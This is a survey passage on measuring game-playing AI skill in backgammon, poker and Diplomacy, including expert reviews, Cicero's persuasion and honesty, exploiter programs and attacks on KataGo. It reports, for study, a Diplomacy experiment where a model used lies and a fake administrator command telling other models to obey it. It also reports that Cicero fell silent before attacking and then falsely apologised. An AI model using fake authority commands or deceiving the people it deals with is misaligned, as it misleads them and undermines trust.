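Dice make backgammon results noisier, so grading decisions helps more. Players call a position's expected value, in points per game, its *equity*. A program estimates equity with a *rollout*, in which it plays the position to the end many times with different dice rolls, choosing the moves for both sides.

*TD Gammon*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 1998 match in which the program TD-Gammon lost to Malcolm Davis by eight points over 100 games. Rollouts showed that TD-Gammon had lost 0.050 points per game through its choice of moves, while Davis had lost 0.183. On these figures, TD-Gammon played better and should have finished about 13 points ahead.

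The usual summary is the error rate, the equity a player gave up divided by the number of decisions, but programs count decisions differently. According to GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, GNU Backgammon divides by the player's own non-trivial decisions, while the program Snowie 4 divides by both players' total moves. In about 300 matches, GNU Backgammon's figure was on average 1.4 times Snowie's. An error rate of 6 thousandths of a point in GNU Backgammon, labeled "Expert" there, is thus about 4.3 in Snowie. According to *Normalizing Errors*, Snowie labels any rate under 4.4 "world-class".

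The size of an error also depends on the match score. *Normalizing Errors* gives an example where the same careless move gives up less than 0.002 points at one score and 0.049 at another, because losing a double game matters much more at the second score. In Diplomacy, the scoring formula can similarly change which order is best.

Error rates are useful because they don't depend on who else is playing. freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) describes a hypothetical backgammon server where only expert programs play. Programs rated around 2100 among humans would be rated lower there, because Elo ratings are relative to the other players, but their error rates would stay the same.

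### DIVAT

Poker's hidden cards make it harder to define a best action. The simplest solution is to compare each action with what the player should have done if all the cards had been visible. Billings and Kan began trying this in 2001 and found it unreliable, as they report in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*. The method penalises a player for betting with the second-best possible hand whenever the opponent happens to hold the best one, even though the bet was sensible. This favours cautious players, who reach the last round with marginal hands less often.

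DIVAT compares the betting in each round with a fixed baseline, a set of simple rules for how many bets a hand of a given strength is worth, without bluffs or traps. The evaluator uses both players' cards to calculate how much the actual betting gained or lost compared with the baseline.

In one poker example, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. The first three shared cards include a king, which gives Alfred a 76% chance of winning. Under the baseline, each player should put in one bet in this round. Instead, Alfred checks, Betty bets, Alfred raises and Betty calls, so each puts in two. Alfred's share of the two extra bets is 0.76 × 2, or about 1.5 bets. He put in one of them himself, so he gains about 0.5 bets on average.

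Here is the whole hand from Alfred's side, in small bets (the size of a bet in the first two rounds):

| Round | Luck of the cards | Gain from decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shared cards | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| After three shared cards | +0.96 | +0.53 |
| After the fourth | +1.45 | +0.73 |
| After the fifth | −12.73 | 0 |

The last card gave Betty a straight, the best possible hand. Alfred bet, Betty raised and he called, exactly as in the baseline, so he got no penalty. He lost 11 small bets on the hand but gained 1.46 from decisions. (A better version of DIVAT, which allows for betting in later rounds, makes this 1.19.)

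Martin Zinkevich and colleagues proved in 2006 that this better version is unbiased, even if the baseline is poor poker. Changing the baseline's settings usually had little effect. Billings and Kan compare the baseline to a crooked measuring stick, which can still show which of two objects is longer.

Billings and Kan estimate that identifying the better of two versions of the program PsOpti would take about 7,260 games using the money won, but 1,200 using DIVAT. In a 7,030-game match between PsOpti1 and the expert Gautam Rao, DIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 7.45.

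Rao won 0.048 small bets per game in that match, but his advantage as measured by DIVAT was 0.011. Billings and Kan call this a small advantage, but the standard error is 0.025, so the match doesn't show who was better. Rao lost 0.080 small bets per game before the shared cards were dealt and gained 0.074 in the next round, a difference that a single total would not show.

DIVAT needs a record of every card, including the ones players folded. It also measures only the difference between two players, so it can't show whether Alfred played well or Betty played badly.

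### Judging a randomised policy

A single action isn't enough to grade a policy that assigns probabilities to several actions. In the earlier example of Berlin and Munich, if Russia tosses a coin, a German player who always covers Berlin has the same average loss, zero, as one who also tosses a coin. But Russia can exploit only the player who always covers Berlin.

Sokota and colleagues explain that the value of a decision in a game with hidden information also depends on what the players would have done in other situations. A large bet with a weak hand can be excellent if the player usually makes such bets with strong hands, and terrible if the opponent knows that such bets are always bluffs.

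Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *PokerBench*, a test for language models with 11,000 poker situations. A solver (a program that calculates near-equilibrium play) supplies the correct action for each. They kept only situations where the solver chooses one action more than half the time.

This makes the answers clearer, but the scoring can still penalize a model for matching the solver. If the solver raises 60% of the time and calls 40%, a model that does the same scores 60% on average, while a model that always raises scores 100%. PokerBench also counts right answers instead of measuring value lost, so folding an excellent hand lowers the score as much as a mistake that loses almost nothing.

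Higher test scores still went with better results among three versions of Llama-3-8B saved at different stages of training on situations similar to those in the test. The versions played 50,000 hands per pairing.

| Versions | Scores on PokerBench | Winner's margin (big blinds per 100 hands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late against middle | 81% and 70% | 25 |
| Middle against early | 70% and 61% | 35 |
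| Late against early | 81% and 61% | 51 |

The version with the higher score won every match. But the late version of Llama lost by 22 big blinds per 100 hands to GPT-4, which had scored only 66%. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's worse strategy happened to exploit weaknesses in Llama's. They compare GPT-4 to a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock. That player never loses to an opponent who mixes rock and scissors equally, even though the opponent's strategy is closer to equilibrium.

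This can happen, but the match lasted only 1,000 hands. If the standard deviation of a single hand were 13 big blinds, as in the AIVAT test between weak programs, the standard error would be about 41 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4's lead is only about half that, so it could easily be luck. Under the same assumption, the 50,000-hand matches would have a standard error of about 6, which makes their results much more convincing.

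### The best order depends on the prediction

In Diplomacy, the best order depends on what six other players will do. In an invented fall turn, Germany has an army in the Ruhr, which borders Belgium and Holland. A French army is holding in Belgium without support, and Holland is an empty supply centre. England has a fleet in the North Sea that will either support the German army into Belgium or sail to Norway.

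Germany can take Holland whatever England does. An attack on Belgium succeeds only with English support. The table gives Germany's expected final score:

| | England supports Germany | England sails to Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany attacks Belgium | 26% | 13% |
| Germany takes Holland | 19% | 19% |

If England supports the attack with probability *q*, attacking Belgium is worth 13 + 13*q* percentage points. It is the better order when *q* is above 46%.

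| Predicted chance of support | Value of attacking Belgium | Value of taking Holland | Loss for attacking | Loss for taking Holland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 22.1% | 19% | 0 | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 15.6% | 19% | 3.4 points | 0 |

Depending on how likely England is to cooperate, the attack is either the best order or an error that loses 3.4 points, almost a quarter of an average player's score. A grader who sees only the board might put that chance at 20%, while the German player, who has good reason to trust England, puts it at 70%. The grader would then count good diplomacy as a tactical mistake.

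Using England's actual order doesn't fix this. Suppose the true chance of support is 70%, so attacking is correct. Attacking still gets a hindsight loss of 6 points whenever England sails away, or 1.8 points on average. Taking Holland gets an average hindsight loss of 4.9 points, so hindsight ranks the two orders correctly over many repetitions. But it penalises even the best choice, and players who rely on allies will collect more of these penalties than players who avoid such situations. Billings and Kan found the same bias in poker.

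An evaluator could grade each order under several predictions and count it as an error only if it loses value under all of them. This would catch few of the mistakes that matter in a game between experts, but it would catch orders that are mistakes whatever the other players do, such as supporting a move that one's own unit isn't making or writing an illegal order. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that the game software rejected 6% to 14% of the orders from the general-purpose language models in its tests.

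### When the program is its own judge

The tested program's own value function is often the easiest source for the estimates in such a table, but it is biased.

Suppose order A is really worth 20% and order B 19%, but the program's value function estimates them at 18% and 20%. The program plays B and gets a loss of zero, while a human who plays A gets a loss of two points. The human made the better choice but scores worse, because the losses are calculated with the same inaccurate value function that the program used to choose its order.

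GNU Backgammon, for example, can choose moves by evaluating the position straight away or by looking two turns ahead, and it is clearly stronger when it looks ahead. If the weaker version grades a game between the two, its error rates make the weaker version look like the favourite, because it agrees with nearly all of its own moves and marks the stronger version's improvements as mistakes.

According to the same documentation, the luck-adjusted result doesn't have this bias. In that result, errors in the value function cancel out on average, as they do in AIVAT, but they don't cancel out when the value function is used to choose the "best" move.

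The bias could be serious in Diplomacy. DORA learned its value function from games against itself, so the function estimates what positions are worth when everybody plays like DORA. If that function graded DORA's decisions, DORA's average loss would probably be close to zero, even though it did slightly worse than an average player in games against people.

A program's own estimates can help readers find the turning points in a game. For each of Ataraxos's Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer, Sokota and colleagues plotted the chance of winning implied by Ataraxos's value network, counting a draw as half a win. The curves show when the program's estimate changed.

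The curve can fall even when Ataraxos hasn't made a mistake, because Niemeijer may have played well or a battle may have revealed an unlucky piece. The network also learned from games between copies of Ataraxos, so it may misjudge positions that only a human would reach. The 15 wins and one loss are evidence of strength that doesn't depend on the network, and the curves add little to them.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by using a separately trained judge, or several judges. Cerioli and colleagues did this kind of check in Go, comparing the engine KataGo's estimates of who would control each part of the board with those of another engine, Leela Zero. If two judges rank the players differently, the ranking depends on the judge. Agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because two programs trained by self-play may share blind spots.

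It also helps to check the judge's estimates against actual scores in games between the kinds of players it will grade, since DORA's estimates might be accurate when copies of DORA play each other but wrong when humans do.

### Replaying critical positions

A program, unlike a person, can face the same position many times without remembering it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* introduces Critical State Analysis, in which researchers pick an important moment and replay that phase 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about one-eightieth of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to play the same number of full games to the game year 1930. An experiment with 120 replays cost less than $10.

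In one experiment, the language model Devstral-Small played all seven powers from the same position with different instructions. Its orders succeeded more often when the prompt repeated the list of possible moves, explained support orders with 12 examples, or left out the orders from earlier turns.

In another experiment, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve their attitudes. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each method of persuasion. Lies succeeded 11% of the time. A fake administrator command, which told the other models to obey Turkey, succeeded 31% of the time. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, so human players would probably respond very differently.

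Neither experiment measured how much value an order lost. Order success is a poor substitute, because a failed move can be a deliberate bounce that protects a supply centre, and a unit that holds may succeed every turn while its owner slowly loses. The researchers wanted fewer holds, and more aggressive prompts cut Mistral-Small's holds from 59% of its orders to 24%. Whole games give better evidence that such prompts help. As France, Devstral-Small won three out of ten games with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one. If the two prompts were equally effective, a gap this large would arise by luck about 2% of the time.

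Replays would be more useful for grading if they also recorded the policy. With 100 replays, an evaluator can estimate how often a program covers Berlin, with a standard error of about five percentage points, and then calculate how much an opponent could gain by knowing that frequency. This solves the problem of judging a randomised policy from one action, at least for programs.

More replays don't make the sample of positions larger, though. A thousand replays of one Turkish crisis measure how well a program handles that crisis, and the researchers may have picked one that suits the program. It would be better to choose positions by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking a random fall turn from each of 100 human games.

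The evaluator could turn these replays into losses by playing out each candidate order to the end of the game many times, as in a backgammon rollout. Scores in single Diplomacy games have a standard deviation of at least 20 points, so detecting a three-point difference between two orders with 80% power would take about 700 games for each order. Programs could play that many, but they would also have to fill the other six seats, and the order that scores best against programs might not be the best one against people.

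## Expert reviewers and tests of separate skills

Strong Diplomacy players can read through a game and explain what someone did well or badly, although no value function is reliable enough to grade every order. Researchers have also tried to measure single skills, such as persuasion, separately from the final score.

### The Diplodocus review

After their 200-game tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to judge the four programs in it. Each expert received seven games from each program, one per country, and no two experts received the same game. The researchers hid usernames and dates, and labelled the programs Agent1 to Agent4, so the experts couldn't tell which was which.

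The experts described each program's strength and its ability to cooperate, then compared all four:

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which is strongest? | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Which is most human-like? | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Which would you like to cooperate with? | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

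All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. But two of the four programs were versions of Diplodocus, so three experts choosing at random would do this one time in eight. Their shared low opinion of DORA is more informative. They called its play "not great", "very weak" and "poor", and it had by far the lowest tournament score of the four.

The experts disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low. Expert 1 called it "exceptional" and Expert 3 "very strong", but Expert 2 called it "very weak", as they had DORA. They also disagreed about how well Diplodocus-High cooperates. Expert 1 rated this ability "low" and Expert 3 rated it "good". Expert 2 saw a "very strong ability to cooperate" in one game but self-defeating fights in others.

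### Why the experts needed shared games

Suppose an expert's verdict on a program is the sum of three parts: the program's true strength, how well it happened to do in the games this expert read (*g*), and the expert's own taste and errors (*j*). The verdicts of two experts then differ by

(*g*₁ − *g*₂) + (*j*₁ − *j*₂).

When two experts read separate games, nobody can tell how much of the difference between their judgments comes from the games and how much from the experts. If both read the same games, the whole difference comes from the experts.

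The first bracket could easily be large here. Diplodocus's scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points per game, so an average over seven games has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 15 points. Expert 2 may have received seven unusually bad games by Diplodocus-Low, or may dislike the way it plays.

Giving the experts separate games did let them cover 21 of each program's 50 games instead of seven. Evaluators can keep much of this coverage by sharing only some of the games. In an animal study, *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, two researchers each scored two thirds of the trials, so they had a third in common. Their scores on that third had a correlation of 0.93. If the Diplomacy experts had shared three of their seven games per program, they would still have covered 15 games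 per program, with 12 games in common in total.

Evaluators can then calculate how well the judges agree. A common measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa, which *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applies to psychiatric interviews:

*κ* = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Here *p* is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts each rate the AI's play as strong in six of the 12 shared games and weak in the other six, and they agree on eight games. They would agree on six by chance, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

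With only 12 games, the standard error of this kappa is about 0.27, so it could reflect fairly good agreement or no agreement beyond chance. Experts could get a more precise figure by grading single turns, since each game has many turns.

Even careful raters often agree only moderately on quality. *RTSGameBench* (2026) describes a test in which four people played pairs of computer-generated strategy games and judged which game in each pair was better. Their agreement, on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62 for how well a game matched its description and 0.51 for fun and balance. They were judging game design rather than play, but "strong play" in Diplomacy may be just as subjective.

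### What reviewers notice

The experts' comments contain information that the scores lack. Expert 1, for example, praised Diplodocus-Low for fighting back from losing positions. A player who recovers from a hopeless position and finishes with four centres gets a low score despite playing excellently.

The experts also explained why programs had trouble with allies. Expert 1 found that BRBot sent friendly signals to every neighbour at once, which gave none of them any information. Expert 3 noticed that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing an alliance to a neighbour that had declined it, instead of looking for another partner. Developers can work on faults like these, which an average score of 23% or 27% does not reveal.

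Expert 1 mainly criticized Diplodocus-Low for gambling too much for tournament play, although its risks were usually correct in single games. This criticism wouldn't apply to a tournament with a best-three rule, like the one Cicero won.

However, experts may mistake unfamiliar play for bad play. Expert 2 complained that Diplodocus-Low abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures", including a game as England in which it was in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who faced Diplodocus in tournaments, told Dharna and colleagues that very similar play was a strength. In one game Diplodocus gave up all of England, which left it unable to build new units, then reconquered it and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra himself now heads for "safe areas" such as Spain and Portugal when he is under attack, instead of defending his home centres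 first.

Expert 2 wrote that these adventures generally failed, which may be true of the games this expert read. But deciding whether abandoning England is good play on average would require more games than anyone has reviewed.

In poker, the results eventually settled a similar question. Top professionals used to avoid bets much larger than the pot because they associated such bets with bad players. Libratus regularly made them in the match it won, and according to Noam Brown, who helped build it, they have since become much more popular at high stakes. A panel of experts reviewing Libratus's hands in 2016 might have marked many of these bets as mistakes.

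### Knowing who won

The experts could see how the games ended, and this influenced at least one of them. Expert 1 wrote that BRBot felt like a better-than-average human, "but the results indicate that it performs at a higher level". Expert 1 also cited Diplodocus-Low's "great results" as evidence of its strength.

A reviewer who knows the result will find it hard to ignore. In the earlier example, Germany correctly covered Berlin and Russia went to Munich. A reviewer who reads the whole game sees a lost centre and a collapsing defence, and may well call Germany's order a blunder.

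This bias also makes the review less useful as a check on the tournament. The experts read games from the tournament, so if Diplodocus-High was lucky in those games, the luck raised its score and may also have raised the experts' opinion of it. The review and the score could then agree partly because the same luck affected both.

An evaluator could stop each game record before an important turn, ask the expert to grade the position and choose orders, and only then show what happened. Alternatively, the evaluator could give some experts complete games and others the same games cut off in, say, 1905. The difference between their grades would show how much knowing the ending affects them.

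Some researchers tell raters to disregard the result. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Raters compared its games with those of the untrained model, without knowing which was which. The researchers showed them everything that happened in each game but told them not to give a high score just because the model's side had won.

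On a scale from 1 to 5, the trained model averaged 2.52 for overall play and the untrained one 1.43. Raters scored the trained model higher in 42 of 74 matched pairs of games and lower in seven. But training had raised its win rate from about 10% to at least 95%, so the raters probably saw it win far more often. Comparing ratings only between games with the same outcome would show whether the instruction worked.

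It is also unclear who did the rating. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people, but they also rechecked the result without the games against the model Qwen3.7-Plus, because of an overlap with "the scalable evaluator". This suggests Qwen3.7-Plus did at least some of the rating.

### Cicero's tactics and its persuasion

A full-press score reflects the quality of both a player's orders and their negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the two in 24 games between people and Cicero. The games took more than 200 human-player hours and produced 27,665 messages.

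Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned orders. Cicero's plans were already in its logs. The researchers could compare both sets with the final orders to see which players had changed their plans.

The researchers also had to work out what each message proposed or promised, so they used *abstract meaning representation* (AMR), a notation that records who does what in a sentence. For example, England's promise to Germany, "I will support you there", becomes a support order for a German fleet moving to Sweden. Annotators translated 8,878 messages from earlier human games, though about half of the messages contained nothing about moves. The researchers then trained a program on these translations to translate new messages.

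A suggestion counted as successful persuasion if the other player hadn't planned the suggested order but then played it. A commitment counted as broken if a player promised an order and didn't play it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
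| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Human players' attempts to persuade another human succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. Both humans and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, or roughly 180 attempts by humans and 560 by Cicero. The gap of ten percentage points in success rate is therefore about three standard errors, if we treat the attempts as independent.

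This gap may come from players' distrust of a computer rather than from Cicero's skill with words. The players knew that Cicero was in the game and often guessed which opponents it was, so they may have ignored its good suggestions. When Cicero was the recipient, human suggestions succeeded only slightly more often than Cicero's, a difference of about one standard error. That fits this explanation, but it could also mean that Cicero hardly reacts to anybody's messages.

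Cicero also made up for its low success rate by writing more. At these rates, each copy of Cicero changed another player's orders about 1.4 times per game, compared with about 1.1 times for each human.

The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared their detector with expert labels on about 4,800 messages. It flagged 39 messages, of which 20 were broken commitments, and missed another eight. False alarms occurred in about 0.4% of messages, half of Cicero's measured rate of broken commitments with humans. If the detector is equally accurate for Cicero and people, correcting for false alarms and misses gives rates of about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to humans and 1.6% for messages between humans. After this correction, people broke their word about three times as often as Cicero, rather than twice as often.

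The detector can't recognise deception about alliances. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to work with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then betrayed it without having promised any particular order. The detector also can't detect silence. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero was about to attack someone, its filter often rejected every honest message, so it stopped writing to that player. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen their message in time, and many players forgave it. This was effective negotiation, but neither measure in the table would count it.

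### Can players tell when someone is lying?

The human players also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie. Their suspicions are better evidence of distrust than of deception. In messages between humans, players told 45 lies and suspected 162 messages, but only five of the suspected messages were lies. If they had picked 162 messages at random, about three would have been lies.

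Players and experts rarely agree on which messages are lies. In 1,611 messages from four games, players marked 75 of their own as lies and experts marked 16, with only three in common. The players and experts gave the same answer for 95% of messages, but almost all of these were messages that neither considered a lie. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.05. They disagreed partly because some players meant a promise when they wrote it and changed their minds later.

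### Did talking help Cicero win?

Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than the humans did with every country, though the gap ranged from 7.9 centres against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy. It was less successful at persuading people than they were at persuading each other, so Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that it wins mainly through tactics.

They tested this more directly in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. These three either wrote normally, sent only content about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Copies that sent only content about moves did best, gaining 0.2 more centres than those that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia increased the number of centres gained by 14 times as much.

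This shows that Cicero's messages make little difference to other copies of Cicero, which rarely change their plans in response. People might respond more. To find out how much negotiation helps against people, researchers would have to enter a Cicero with restricted messages in games with humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten such games, which would be enough to detect only a huge drop in Cicero's results.

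Jonathan May, a member of the team, put the conclusion more strongly. Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* quotes him as calling Cicero's messages "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is actually doing. The team's count doesn't support the claim about mismatched messages very well, since Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did. But after the games, only 17% of players agreed that the AIs had communicated transparently, compared with 45% for the humans.

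### A language model as judge of negotiation

Experts can't read every message in thousands of games. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to check the messages for eight tactics: discussing moves, passing on information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts.

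To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages. They tried three small language models with four prompts, and Qwen3-8B, given both written instructions and examples, came closest to their labels. Its agreement with the researchers was moderate on average, and better than that of paid crowd workers who had labelled the same messages.

They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of "yes" answers. They chose it because kappa can be very low for rare tactics even when judges agree on nearly every message. The three researchers' agreement with one another was 0.68.

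But AC1 can be high even when a judge never finds what it is looking for. Suppose 5% of messages contain an apology and the judge always answers "no". It agrees with the experts 95% of the time, so its AC1 is 0.95 and its kappa is zero. For the lie marks above, where kappa was 0.05, AC1 is 0.94. Li and colleagues' judge did best on apologies and compliments, which are both rare, so part of that success may be agreement that most messages contain neither. The share of apologies that the judge finds would be more informative, but 128 messages contain too few apologies to measure it well.

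Li and colleagues then used Qwen3-8B to label the messages in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. Players who used any of the eight tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves, at 0.24, which explains only about 6% of the variance in gains.

Players who write more also use more of every tactic. When the researchers adjusted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but reassuring others, sharing personal thoughts and passing on information were associated with smaller gains.

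None of this shows that a tactic causes success. Players with a promising attack have more moves to discuss, and players who are losing may need to reassure nervous allies. Eventual winners used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, so centre counts alone don't explain the link, but two players with five centres can still have very different prospects. An experiment could settle the question by having a program build rapport in a random half of its games.

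The researchers also gave three language models 1,000 situations from the human games and had each write the next message. All three used the tactics in different proportions from people, especially reassurance and personal thoughts. Training them on 18,420 messages from turns in which the human players gained centres brought their style closer to that of people. The researchers had checked their judge only on messages written by people, so it may make different mistakes with messages from language models.

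The retrained models also didn't play any games. A model that apologises and compliments as often as a good human player may still choose the wrong ally, and this test wouldn't reveal it.

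## Searching for weaknesses through repeated play

Expert reviewers can find only the faults that appear in the games they read. An opponent who plays the same program many times can experiment until they find a weakness, then steer later games towards it.

Gray and colleagues noticed that when one country was about to win unless the others united, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. SearchBot considers only a sample of the possible orders, and in some of these positions none of the sampled orders could have stopped the leader. It still averaged 26.6% on webDiplomacy, where its opponents didn't know which player it was. An opponent who knew about this weakness could try to get ahead early and count on SearchBot not to join a coalition against them.

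### Average and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is its expected score against a stated population of opponents, while its worst-case strength is its expected score against the opponents who do best against it. An *exploiter* is a player or program that looks for weaknesses in one fixed opponent, and *exploitability* measures how much the best possible exploiter could gain.

For Diplomacy, Gray and colleagues define exploitability with one exploiter and six copies of the program. Seven copies playing each other average 1/7 of the score, so the formula simplifies to

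exploitability = best exploiter's average score over the seven countries − 1/7.

This can't be negative, because an exploiter could always play exactly as the program does and average 14.3%.

Nobody can calculate the best exploiter's score in a game as large as Diplomacy, so researchers train or recruit an exploiter and measure its score. That score is a lower limit, since a better exploiter might score more. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) showed that a trained exploiter's score approaches the best possible score in small games, where a computer can calculate it exactly.

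Programs with similar average results can differ greatly in the worst case. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared two programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, the 2022 competition champion ByteRL and Rubin's own program, which searches ahead. Each won about half of its games against the other. Rubin then trained an attacker against each program. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90% of its games, while the one trained against Rubin's program won only 62%.

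This comparison is a little unfair to ByteRL because Rubin's program was given its opponent's deck list in the attack test but not in those even games. With the list, a similar version beat ByteRL about 60% of the time. But the 28-point gap between the attackers' results is probably too large for the deck list to explain fully.

### Two champions against six copies

Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried to look for weaknesses in three no-press programs. Moore and Fried had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, widely considered the world championship of full-press Diplomacy.

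In each game, one expert faced six copies of the same program. The experts played 35 games against each of three programs, five as each country. The three programs were DipNet, an improved network for imitating humans by Gray and colleagues, and SearchBot, which uses the improved network to search for better orders.

| Opponents | Humans' average | Difference from 14.3% | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
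| Six copies of DipNet | 39.1% | +24.8 points | 8 points |
| Six copies of the imitation network | 22.5% | +8.2 | 7 |
| Six copies of SearchBot | 5.7% | −8.6 | 4 |

Gray and colleagues don't publish standard errors, so the ones here are calculated as if every game were either an outright win or a zero. That is probably close to the truth, because most of the five-game averages for single countries are multiples of 20%.

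The humans clearly exploited DipNet, scoring 2.7 times the baseline. Their 22.5% against the imitation network is only about one standard error above the baseline, so it could be luck. Against SearchBot they scored 5.7%, less than they would have by copying its play, so that figure can't be an estimate of what the best exploiter would score. It shows that two excellent players didn't find a weakness they could use regularly.

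Gray and colleagues describe SearchBot as "unexploitable by expert humans", a stronger claim than 35 games can support. If the humans' 5.7% score came from two wins, the 95% interval for their expected score extends to about 19%. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an exploiter only if that player's expected score is about 33% or more.

The result is somewhat more impressive because the humans probably faced a weaker version of SearchBot. It took about two minutes per turn in these games, compared with about 20 minutes in most of its webDiplomacy games.

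### What the humans could learn

With each country, the human played five games against DipNet, then five against the imitation network, and finally five against SearchBot. By the time they faced SearchBot, they had played that country ten times against similar networks. SearchBot chooses from orders to which its imitation network assigns high probability, so some of this experience should have been useful.

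The humans' scores fell from one program to the next, although learning should have raised them. The fixed order therefore probably makes SearchBot's advantage over the other two programs look smaller than it was. But the humans may also have become tired, or kept using tricks that worked only against DipNet. Gray and colleagues could have checked for these effects by varying the order from country to country, since three programs have only six possible orders.

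Averages also hide what a player learns during a series. Suppose a human loses three games as France, discovers a winning plan and wins the next two. The human's win rate over the five games is 40%, even though the program will now lose to that plan every time.

The humans who played against SearchBot averaged 40% as France and zero with the other six countries. They may have just found a weakness in how it plays against France, but this could easily be luck. If they won two of the 35 games and the wins fell at random, both would be with the same country 12% of the time. Gray and colleagues report only averages by country, which aren't enough to tell whether it was luck, though another twenty games as France probably would have been.

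### A trained exploiter finds more

Gray and colleagues also trained exploiter programs. Each exploiter started as a copy of the network it was attacking, then practised against six fixed copies of that network. Because these opponents were fixed, the exploiter could treat them as part of the environment and learn by trial and error.

The trained exploiter scored at least 54% against the imitation network, while the human experts scored 22.5% against the same network with the same settings. The humans therefore missed most of the available gain. The maximum may be well above 54%, since BRBot scored 69.3% against six copies of this network, though those copies used a less random setting that may have made them easier to predict.

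Training an exploiter against SearchBot would have been too slow, because SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn. Gray and colleagues instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot's play, then trained the exploiter against that network. The exploiter scored at least 42%, nearly three times the baseline.

They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitator, which is reasonable because the imitator is a weaker player and doesn't search. But this leaves a wide range of possibilities for how exploitable SearchBot is. The humans' 5.7% is too low to be the best exploiter's score, and the 42% is for a different program.

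Gray and colleagues also checked SearchBot's calculations for single turns and found they came close to an equilibrium. The check covered only the orders SearchBot had sampled, and assumed everybody would play like the imitation network after that turn. It can't detect a weakness that comes from leaving out the right order, as in the endgames where SearchBot fails to stop a leader.

### Six copies make an unusual table

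A human playing against six copies of SearchBot is the only player who chooses moves differently. The copies don't communicate, but they run the same calculation about one another, and Gray and colleagues found that separate runs of the search produced compatible equilibria. The copies can therefore coordinate well, which may have lowered the humans' scores even if SearchBot had plenty of weaknesses.

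SearchBot itself did very badly among six copies of DORA, so the 5.7% doesn't show that Moore and Fried are weaker players than SearchBot.

If DipNet defends badly against a certain attack, a human facing six copies of it can use that attack against every neighbour in turn. In an ordinary game with one DipNet and six people, only DipNet's neighbours could easily use the attack, and other players might take some of the captured centres. The 39.1% therefore probably overstates how much one person could gain from a single DipNet.

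The arrangement does test whether the program's style would hold up in the longer term. Gray and colleagues point out that if a program is very strong, people may start to copy its style, and others may then learn to beat that style. A table with six copies of the program is the extreme case, where everyone else already plays that way.

But it doesn't measure how a single program does in the worst case, when all six opponents attack it together. No player could score well then, so testing this wouldn't distinguish good programs from bad ones. A more useful test would seat one identified SearchBot with six experts who had studied it but each played for their own score.

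### The attack on KataGo

Go is a two-player game, so a program's losses to an exploiter are easier to interpret. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups they completely surround. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers trained against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The attackers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict its moves. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented these passes, they trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

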